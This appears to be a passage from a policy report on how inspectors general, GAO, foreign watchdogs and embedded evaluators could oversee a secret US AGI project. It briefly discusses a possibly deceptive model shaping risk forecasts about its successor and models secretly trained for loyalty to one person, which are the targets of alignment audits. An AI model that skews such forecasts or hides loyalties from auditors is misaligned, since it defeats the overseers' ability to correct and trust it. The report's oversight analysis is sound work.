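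A risk-monitoring team would advise the board. Before each checkpoint, it would estimate the probability of each serious outcome, such as people losing control of the model, and the overall risk of catastrophe. It would also forecast the risk several steps ahead. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody has an established method for this and that both AI experts and professional forecasters disagree widely. She suggests that the team might use the project's own models to forecast, if the board agreed. That would be risky if the model might be deceptive, because its forecast could affect whether the project went ahead with the model's successor.

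These two bodies would make an inspector general's job easier. The board would set limits on acceptable risk, giving auditors a standard they now lack. Auditors could also compare the risk team's old forecasts with what happened, and check whether managers had pressed the team to lower an estimate before a vote. They could do much of this without being able to estimate the risk themselves.

### Plans that leave the inspector general out

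*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) has a chapter on who should control a superintelligence, meaning AI that is far more capable than people at everything, but the chapter doesn't mention inspectors general. It uses the nuclear chain of command as an example of how to balance security, speed and democratic accountability. Harris and Harris would start by working out which decisions a few people could make on the spot and which should go to someone more accountable to voters. They also want someone to test whether the people in charge are under duress or foreign influence. They leave open how many people should approve a major decision, which decisions count as major, and who should do the testing.

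Their most practical advice is that overseers should talk to the project's researchers directly and constantly. Dozens of people in AI companies and the government complained to them that companies use their policy teams to filter what officials hear. They also want whistleblower protections and a duty to report problems. An inspector general's office could do this work, since it already interviews staff and takes complaints.

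Harris and Harris make two other choices that would affect an inspector general, although they don't discuss the effect. They think the Energy Department would probably have to own the project, and the energy secretary has the weakest power to block an audit. But they also want "no-year" funding, which doesn't expire at the end of the fiscal year, so that budget disputes can't freeze the project. They accept that Congress would lose some control over the money. That would also weaken an inspector general, because a threat to cut off funds is one of the few ways Congress can make an agency act on a report.

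Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers how a few people could use AI to seize power, and one of its main concerns is a head of state doing so. Forethought fears that a single national project would make this easier. If the project's models were far ahead of everyone else's, outsiders would struggle to find out whether someone had trained them to be secretly loyal to one person. Forethought recommends against centralizing AI development unless necessary to reduce other risks. If the government did it anyway, Forethought recommends oversight by legislative committees, courts and, ideally, allied countries.

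Forethought's list doesn't include inspectors general, which is understandable because a president planning a coup could dismiss the inspector general first. But an inspector general could oversee the "alignment audits" that Forethought also recommends, in which investigators search a model for hidden objectives. The auditors would need the model's internal workings, its training data, its training code and the history of changes to that code. An inspector general has a legal right to much of this material if the agency holds it. Forethought warns that the project's own AI tools might share any secret loyalty in the model, so the auditors would need tools from outside the project.

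In a later policy article, Forethought calls for someone to draft a template for a government-led AI project. It expects the government to design such a project in a crisis, when officials tend to use whatever plan is ready. The template would include external audits, oversight that works despite classification, and sunset clauses. The article only sketches these features. It proposes a larger role for GAO in auditing national-security AI but doesn't mention inspectors general, so whoever writes the template could easily leave them out.

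In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) argues against a national project. He would rather have companies with shareholders from around the world build AGI under government rules. One of his worries about a secret project is democratic control. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died.

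Because ordinary regulation would be too slow for AGI, Bostrom suggests that companies meet regularly with a government task force, host government officials on their premises, or answer to an oversight board. He doesn't suggest an inspector general. Under his model, an inspector general could examine the officials on the task force, but not the company unless it had a government contract or grant.

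Two works on broader AI oversight do mention inspectors general. Caputo proposes that each agency evaluate its own AI, with inspectors general and GAO checking those evaluations and investigating failures. Checking evaluations would require less technical skill than testing the models from scratch. A central office, possibly in the White House budget office, would review the systems with the greatest impact. No statutory inspector general covers the budget office, so if the reviews took place there, the most important ones could go without an inspector general's audit. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recommends independent AI oversight bodies with subpoena power and compares them to inspectors general, but these bodies could also impose penalties, which inspectors general can't do.

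No bill in Congress appears to create an inspector general for AI. The 2026 proposals for new inspectors general are about fraud. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill for one in January, and it went to the Finance Committee, according to wtfvote.us' *Special Inspector General for Program Fraud Act* (2026). In April, Representative Pete Sessions proposed a permanent inspector general for fraud in the Treasury Department, as Nextgov's *Sessions introduces bill to set up a new Treasury fraud watchdog* (2026) reported. The House has since taken up a bill to create that office with government-wide authority, according to the Congressional Record's *Fraud Prevention and Accountability Act*. Some Republicans are thus still willing to create inspectors general, even after Trump dismissed many of them.

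### Afghanistan

Congress created the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) in 2008. The law barred officials of the Defense Department, the State Department and USAID from stopping SIGAR's audits, investigations or subpoenas. SIGAR had about 200 staff at its height and reported to Congress every quarter.

SIGAR's final report covered $148.2 billion of spending. It documented 1,327 cases of waste, fraud and abuse, worth between $26 billion and $29.2 billion, according to The Media Line's *SIGAR Watchdog Final Report*. Particle.news' *Watchdog's Final Audit Faults $148 Billion Afghanistan Reconstruction as a Failure* reports that SIGAR's investigations led to 171 convictions and recovered nearly $1.7 billion. SIGAR had also warned that the Taliban might return to power, but the government largely ignored its warnings, according to Defense One's *The $148 billion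 failure* (2025).

SIGAR's auditors depended on the people they were auditing. They needed military escorts to reach dangerous parts of Afghanistan, and the acting inspector general, Gene Aloise, thanked those escorts in the final report (SIGAR (2026)). Auditors of a secret AI project would need a manager to grant them access to it, and the manager would have more reason to refuse than a soldier had to refuse an escort.

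Officials also made information harder to get. The military classified figures that SIGAR had published on the Afghan forces. In 2019 it stopped assessing how many districts the Afghan government controlled, so SIGAR had no new assessments to request. The managers of an AI project could likewise stop running a safety test that kept producing bad results. After the Taliban took over in 2021, SIGAR's head, John Sopko, complained to Congress that the State Department and USAID were refusing to cooperate.

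According to Lawfare, the annual defense law for 2025 required SIGAR to produce a final audit and close on January 31, 2026. SIGAR's website is no longer active, but the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, has posted a copy of the final report online. If a special inspector general for a secret project closed, outsiders couldn't preserve its reports this way.

### The bank rescue

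An AGI project could make its first big commitments before the Senate had confirmed an inspector general to oversee it. This happened with the Troubled Asset Relief Program. In October 2008 Congress gave the Treasury up to $700 billion to stabilize the financial system through the program, and created a special inspector general (SIGTARP) to oversee it. By the time Neil Barofsky, a former prosecutor, took the job in December, the Treasury had put more than $100 billion into the largest banks.

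The law didn't clearly settle whether the treasury secretary could supervise Barofsky. In 2009 the Treasury asked the Justice Department for an opinion. Barofsky objected that he was independent, and the Treasury withdrew the question. If the Justice Department had decided against him, the Treasury could have claimed more control over his investigations.

SIGTARP's cases led to hundreds of convictions and recovered more than $11 billion. Barofsky had less success in changing the program. When he left in 2011, he complained that the Treasury had done far more for banks than for the homeowners it had promised to help. By law, how long the office lasted depended on the government's remaining investments in the program, and SIGTARP has now wound down, according to the Congressional Research Service.

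Both special inspectors general, Barofsky and Sopko, did best against people who stole money or lied to get it. Both found it much harder to influence decisions made by honest managers. Fraud could be a problem in an AGI project too, but the greater danger is that honest managers decide to use an unsafe model.

### Would a special inspector general work for a secret AI project?

Congress could address the prohibition power by copying the Afghanistan law's ban on stopping audits. Each existing power to stop an audit applies to a particular agency's inspector general, so a new office would start without that restriction. The intelligence agencies would probably ask Congress to add one, as the CIA director did in effect in 1989. Even a firm ban wouldn't put the auditors on the access list, so the law would also need to specify who adds them and how quickly. None of the AGI plans discusses the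 prohibition power. Hastings-Woodhouse sees the Defense Department's inspector general as a useful foundation but doesn't mention that the defense secretary could stop the office's work.

A special inspector general would be at least as exposed to the president as an ordinary one. SIGAR and SIGTARP had the usual protection that Congress must be notified before a removal, a requirement Trump ignored in 2025. When he signed the law creating a special inspector general for pandemic spending in 2020, he objected to a clause requiring the official to tell Congress about refused requests for information. He said he would not treat it as allowing such reports without presidential supervision. A president could also leave the post empty. Harris and Harris ask how a project could remove compromised people without letting anyone abuse that power, but don't answer. Forethought's proposal comes closest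 to a solution because it involves members of Congress and judges, whom the president can't dismiss.

Hastings-Woodhouse deals most directly with the shortage of experts. She suggests recruiting board members from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and from independent research groups such as METR and Redwood Research. She thinks the audit team could draw on much the same people and could also hire risk managers from other dangerous industries. She warns that publishing research on machine learning doesn't make someone an expert on catastrophic risk, and cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most hadn't heard of basic ideas in that field.

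The project might first recruit many of the independent experts an inspector general would need, and those who remained would need clearances. Harris and Harris consider the government's clearance process far too slow for the project's own contractors and suggest using private background checks instead. Private checks wouldn't help an auditor get access to a compartmented program unless the government changed its rules.

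AI companies might train existing auditors. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (August 2026) announced $5 million in training, technical support and credits for government oversight bodies. OpenAI also plans to test tools that would let reviewers see what an AI system was asked, what it answered and what other software it used. It promises that the oversight bodies will control the evidence and findings, and that the tools will work with other companies' models where feasible. This could help an inspector general's staff, but $5 million is small beside OpenAI's defense agreement, worth up to $200 million. If OpenAI helped build the secret model, the auditors would be relying on a company they were supposed to examine.

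A special inspector general would need time to hire staff and get them security clearances, and a new office can start badly. SIGAR's first head resigned in 2011, after other inspectors general found serious weaknesses in its work. The war in Afghanistan lasted long enough for SIGAR to recover and produce another decade of reports. An AGI project might finish before its inspector general had a working team, so Congress would have to create the office before the project began.

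## Which changes would make the check harder to block or dismiss?

Congress could do much more to keep an inspector general from being blocked than from being fired. It can narrow the prohibition powers, require regular reports and withhold money without limiting whom the president may fire. *Trump v. Slaughter*, which struck down job protection for the FTC's commissioners, therefore threatens those reforms only indirectly. Moving the auditors into the legislative branch would protect their jobs but make it harder for them to get access to a compartmented program.

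All of these changes need a new law, and a president could veto it. According to the Congressional Research Service, Justice Gorsuch made a similar point in *Slaughter*, that Congress may need a veto-proof majority to take power back from agencies the president now controls. In 2022 Congress put its inspector general reforms into the annual defense act, which presidents are reluctant to veto. But Congress has to want the reforms, and Executive Functions blames Congress for much of the control Trump has gained over inspectors general.

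### Narrower powers to stop an audit

The defense secretary can currently stop a whole audit because part of it needs intelligence information. Congress could replace this power with one like the energy secretary's, which covers withholding certain information but not ending an audit. For AI projects, the law could also bar the defense secretary from withholding safety test results, security reviews and approval records. The secretary could still withhold targets or the names of sources.

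Congress could build a better notice rule mostly from existing statutes. The intelligence directors must explain a ban to Congress within seven days, and the Homeland Security inspector general must tell Congress whether he or she agrees with one. Congress could apply both requirements to every ban and add a summary of what the auditors had found before it. It could also make each ban lapse after 90 days unless the secretary justified it again.

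None of this would stop officials who delay instead of refusing. The law could make stalling less useful by treating any access request that goes unanswered for 30 days as a formal refusal, with the same notice to Congress.

The legal risk is moderate. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for how agencies do their work, and a duty to notify Congress appears to be such a rule. A limit on withholding secrets carries more risk, because presidents have long claimed constitutional control over national-security information. A president could sign the law but announce that he would interpret it as leaving that control intact.

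The best objection is that a president who can't stop an audit can still replace the inspector general conducting it. Just Security's *Should Inspectors General be Moved to the Legislative Branch?* reports that Trump replaced René Rocque, the Education Department's acting inspector general, in June 2025. Less than two weeks earlier, she had told Congress that officials had unreasonably denied her office documents and interviews, so Congress did at least learn of the refusals before she lost the job.

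### Reports that fall due automatically

An inspector general can avoid examining a project the president favors by leaving it off the work plan. Congress could remove that choice by requiring quarterly reports on the project, as it does for long military operations. Special inspectors general had to include a "detailed statement" of their programs' spending in each quarterly report, according to the Congressional Research Service. A report on an AI project could list every failed safety test, refused request for records, and step that managers approved over a written objection.

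Each year, inspectors general must also write a statement naming their agency's "most serious management and performance challenges", which the agency head must publish unaltered. The Defense Department's inspector general could use the statement to warn about weak AI testing without revealing that a secret program exists.

*Slaughter* poses little risk here, since agencies have sent Congress such reports for decades. The quality of the reports is a harder problem. Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service say inspectors general focus too much on compliance and output. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit, compares this to counting the people who attend a job training program instead of tracking who got and kept a job. A quarterly AI report could similarly give the number of safety tests without showing whether the model was safe. Required reports also take up staff time,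 and the intelligence community's inspector general has already had to postpone discretionary work to finish tasks Congress assigned.

### Money that depends on access

Agencies seldom face consequences for refusing to give inspectors general records. Congress could release a project's money in stages and withhold the next stage during a dispute over access. Just Security cites a precedent in which Congress used the funding of the Commerce Department's general counsel to make the department give records to its inspector general.

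Withholding money that officials want for something else works better than barring them from spending money to refuse access, because refusing costs almost nothing. A law passed in December 2014 barred the Justice Department from spending money to deny its inspector general timely access to records. The FBI kept withholding them, and the inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported this to Congress in February 2015. In the defense act of December 2025, Congress instead held back a quarter of the travel budget of the defense secretary's office until the department handed over unedited video of the boat strikes.

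This reform probably has the firmest legal basis, because the Constitution gives Congress control of spending. Congress would have to word the funding condition carefully, though. If the money stopped whenever the president dismissed an inspector general, a court might treat the condition as a limit on the president's removal power.

Stopping a national AI project over a file dispute would be a drastic step, and members of Congress who feared losing a race with China would probably waive the condition. If funding required the inspector general's signature, the office would also have something close to a veto, which it shouldn't hold. After hearing from the inspector general, a congressional committee should decide whether to withhold money, and it could start with the managers' travel funds or the general counsel's budget.

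### Protection from dismissal

In May 2026, a month before *Slaughter*, *The Case for More Independent and Effective Inspectors General* (Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman, 2026) proposed fixed terms, budget safeguards and a rule that a president needs good cause to remove an inspector general. An earlier letter to congressional leaders, POGO's *Former Inspectors General Call on Congress to Pass Overdue Reforms*, also asked for the good-cause rule. After *Slaughter*, courts would probably strike down that rule for inspectors general whom the president appoints, though the Congressional Research Service considers the decision's effect on them unclear.

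Congress could try to save the rule by letting department heads appoint inspectors general, because the Supreme Court has twice upheld job protection for officers appointed that way. But defense secretaries would then choose their own auditors. In 2009 GAO's general counsel, Gary Kepplinger, told Congress that an inspector general is more independent the further the appointing official is from the agency. *Slaughter* also leaves open whether the president could remove such officers directly, so Congress might give up independent appointment and still not get job protection.

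A fixed term without a rule requiring good cause for removal would be lawful but weak, since the president could still end it early. The existing requirement to give Congress 30 days' notice before a removal may be the most Congress can get. A president can comply with it, as President Biden did in 2024 when he removed the Railroad Retirement Board's inspector general.

### The fight over CIGIE

While outside experts were proposing stronger protections, the House was considering a bill to abolish CIGIE, the inspectors general's joint council. The council sets professional standards, has the offices review one another's work, and recommends candidates for vacant posts. Its Integrity Committee investigates inspectors general accused of misconduct.

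The *Restoring Integrity and Efficiency to Inspector General Oversight Act of 2026* (2026) would end the council a year after becoming law and give some of its work to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026). Representative Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 16, and the committee approved it six days later.

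Committee chairman James Comer's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9725* (2026) would have OMB write the standards for inspections, run the public website for reports and mediate when two inspectors general disagreed over who should review something. OMB would not mediate disputes under the intelligence community inspector general's own statute. But if the Treasury and Homeland Security inspectors general disagreed about who should review the government's early access to AI models, OMB, a White House office, would mediate. The defense secretary would also notify OMB, instead of the council's chair, about new overseas military operations that inspectors general must cover.

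Comer calls the council a "bureaucratic mess" that has failed to help inspectors general who asked for assistance, and Higgins accuses the Integrity Committee of partisan bias. Their best evidence is the Integrity Committee's delays. In a July letter to the council, the House Oversight Committee (2026) complained that none of five investigations completed between October 2020 and March 2025 had met the legal limit of 150 days. GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026) reports 16,245 complaints over the same period, which led to 460 cases for review. GAO recommended eight improvements and the council agreed to them, so the delays are a better argument for repairing the Integrity Committee than for abolishing it.

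Fifteen former inspectors general opposed the bill in a letter published by POGO (2026). Some had served only in an acting role, and three had chaired the council. They accepted that the system could be improved but thought this bill would make it less credible. Nonprofits also opposed the bill in CREW's *Letter in opposition to H.R. 9725* (2026), and American Oversight warned in *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability* (2026) that it would put the White House in charge of overseeing inspectors general. John Roth, a former Homeland Security inspector general, argues in POGO's *Congress Should Reject Newest Attempt To Defang Watchdogs* (2026) that inspectors general need peers to stay independent. He writes that the council spoke for all of them when agencies withheld information.

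In September, a panel of the council's former leaders recommended reforming the council but admitted that their proposals had tradeoffs (Newhouse, 2026, *Inspectors general are facing an identity crisis*). The earlier letter from former inspectors general proposed sending Congress the council's lists of recommended candidates, a modest idea that still seems useful. Senators could then ask why a nominee wasn't on the list. The president could still nominate anyone, so *Slaughter* would not be an obstacle.

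The bill's opponents are right that OMB is a poor replacement, because it works for the president and has no inspector general of its own. But the present council isn't well protected from OMB either. Its executive chairperson is an OMB official, and in 2025 OMB shut the council down for more than a month by withholding its money. Inspectors general have asked Congress to fund the council directly instead of through contributions from their offices. Direct funding alone wouldn't be enough, because OMB also controls the release of money that Congress appropriates. The law would also have to make the release automatic.

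### Moving inspectors general into the legislative branch

Just Security proposes moving inspectors general's offices into the legislative branch, where the president couldn't dismiss their heads. Its model is GAO, which Congress created in 1921 because it didn't want the executive branch to audit itself. GAO's head, the comptroller general, serves one 15-year term and can't be removed by the president alone. President Wilson had vetoed an earlier version of the law over that restriction.

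*Slaughter* is less of a threat to this plan than to a good-cause rule. The Court was concerned with agencies that enforce the law against private parties, whereas these auditors would report to Congress on the government. But in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not have executive powers. Inspectors general who moved would therefore probably lose their powers to make arrests and carry out search warrants, though that would be a small loss for AI oversight.

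The larger loss would be access to agency information. Laguarda (2021), in *Challenges to the Independence of Inspectors General in Robust Congressional Oversight*, says inspectors general are valuable to Congress partly because they are "hard-wired" into the executive branch. POGO's *Strengthening Government Watchdogs* also finds that they typically get documents and interviews more easily than Congress's own auditors. Some can search an agency's computer systems directly, without having to request files.

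That advantage is smaller in secret work, where the intelligence community's inspector general often has to ask agencies to retrieve records. Still, a program manager could more easily turn away an employee of Congress than a colleague from the same department, and the president's lawyers would have a stronger argument for doing so. Congress would do better to keep the existing offices and add a second auditor that the president can't dismiss.

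### A larger role for the Government Accountability Office

GAO could be that second auditor. It has cleared staff who examine classified weapons programs, and in 2021 it published a framework for auditing AI. But its access is weakest at the intelligence agencies. Intelligence Community Directive 114, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2011, generally requires agencies to cooperate with GAO but makes an exception for "core" intelligence work, including collection operations, analysis, counterintelligence and funding. Agencies may share such information case by case but generally don't have to. A secret model that analyzed intercepted messages would almost certainly fall under the exception.

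GAO can sue most agencies for records, but not for records about activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. In 2002 a federal judge dismissed its one major lawsuit, which sought records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, because the comptroller general had no standing to sue.

Congress could give GAO an express right to audit any AI project above a certain size, including those at the intelligence agencies, whenever an intelligence committee asks. *Slaughter* would be a minor risk because GAO is already outside the president's control. The executive branch would instead argue that the president decides who sees secrets.

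The intelligence committees might object too, since they have traditionally guarded their own oversight of the agencies, and every additional auditor with access is another possible source of leaks. GAO isn't fully insulated from politics either. The president nominates the comptroller general, and Gene Dodaro's term ended in December 2025, which gave Trump the chance to choose a successor. Earlier that year, House appropriators proposed cutting GAO's budget by almost half, but Congress didn't do so.

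### Australia's inspector-general

Australia shows what a stronger inspector general inside the executive branch could look like. Its Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security oversees the main intelligence agencies under the 1986 *Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security Act*. The governor-general appoints the inspector-general for up to five years on the government's advice, but the prime minister must first consult the leader of the opposition. The government can remove the inspector-general only for reasons such as misbehavior or incapacity, not over a disagreement.

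Ministers can't stop an inquiry or tell the inspector-general how to do the job. The prime minister can require an inquiry, but the inspector-general can also start one without permission. The office can inspect an agency's records without waiting for a complaint.

The inspector-general can also order any person with relevant information to hand over documents or answer questions under oath, including someone who has left the government. Refusing is a crime. Witnesses must answer even if doing so might incriminate them, but prosecutors generally can't use their answers against them. Under such a law, the inspectors general who reviewed the US warrantless surveillance program could have made John Yoo and David Addington answer questions.

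The office reviews agencies' conduct for propriety as well as legality. This could help with AI, because agencies may use it in ways no specific rule covers. The inspector-general could examine an agency's model under existing law and criticize a careless decision even if it broke no rule.

The Australian office also has limits. It can recommend but can't order an agency to stop, and it may examine a minister's conduct only as far as reviewing an agency requires. Its reviews can also come late. In 2011 Vivienne Thom, then the inspector-general, examined how Australian agencies had handled the case of Mamdouh Habib, an Australian whom the United States had sent to Egypt for detention ten years earlier. She found that Australia's security service should have asked how Egypt would treat him before it supplied information that interrogators might use.

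The United States could let inspectors general question former officials and inspect without an agency head's consent, as Australia does. *Slaughter* makes Australia's limit on removal much harder to copy. Congress would also have to decide whether to bar the use of witnesses' answers against them. The Fifth Amendment would require this protection if Congress forced witnesses to speak, and it could make later prosecutions harder.

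### Britain's second signature

Britain requires outside approval before its agencies use some of their most intrusive powers. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a judicial commissioner must usually approve a minister's warrant to intercept communications before it takes effect. The commissioners, who are serving or retired senior judges, check whether the minister was entitled to find the surveillance necessary and proportionate. In an emergency, the warrant can take effect at once, but a commissioner must review it within three working days.

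This shows that outsiders can review secret decisions within days. A similar rule for AI could require a second signature before a project gave a model access to intercepted messages. But judges have centuries of case law on searches and almost none on whether a model is safe to run, so they would need technical advisers. The commissioners also refuse very few warrants, which could mean that agencies prepare careful applications or that the commissioners defer to ministers.

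The British body that approves warrants also inspects how the agencies use them, but an AI project should keep those two jobs apart.

### Evaluators who stay on site

AI companies have begun to try another way for outside overseers to keep up with fast decisions. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

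A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with the company. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Evaluators like these could give an inspector general earlier warnings and the technical skills that most auditors lack. METR can tell the public if Anthropic ignores a warning, but evaluators in a compartmented program would have to report to the inspector general and cleared members of Congress instead. The officials who decide what to redact from their reports might work for the department that runs the project, so Congress should get the full text, with redactions only in copies for people without access.

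The companies also chose to let the evaluators in. In a government project, the inspector general should hire the evaluators and rely on the office's legal right to records, so that a manager couldn't end the arrangement after a bad report. The law would need to reserve places for the evaluators on the access list before work began. Recruiting could still be difficult. People who join such programs usually accept lifelong limits on what they may publish about the work, and a researcher who wants to write openly about AI safety might refuse.

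Evaluators who spend years beside a team can also start to think like it. Carmen Segarra, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York examiner stationed at Goldman Sachs, said the New York Fed fired her in 2012 because she wouldn't soften a critical finding. The New York Fed denied this, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit. But a review the New York Fed commissioned in 2009 had already found its staff too deferential to banks and afraid to speak up.

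The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has dealt with the same risk by limiting how long its resident inspectors stay at one power plant, traditionally to seven years. An AI project would need shorter stays, perhaps a year or two, with overlaps so that each new evaluator could learn from the one leaving. Each evaluator should also have the right to send a written dissent to the intelligence committees without the inspector general's signature.
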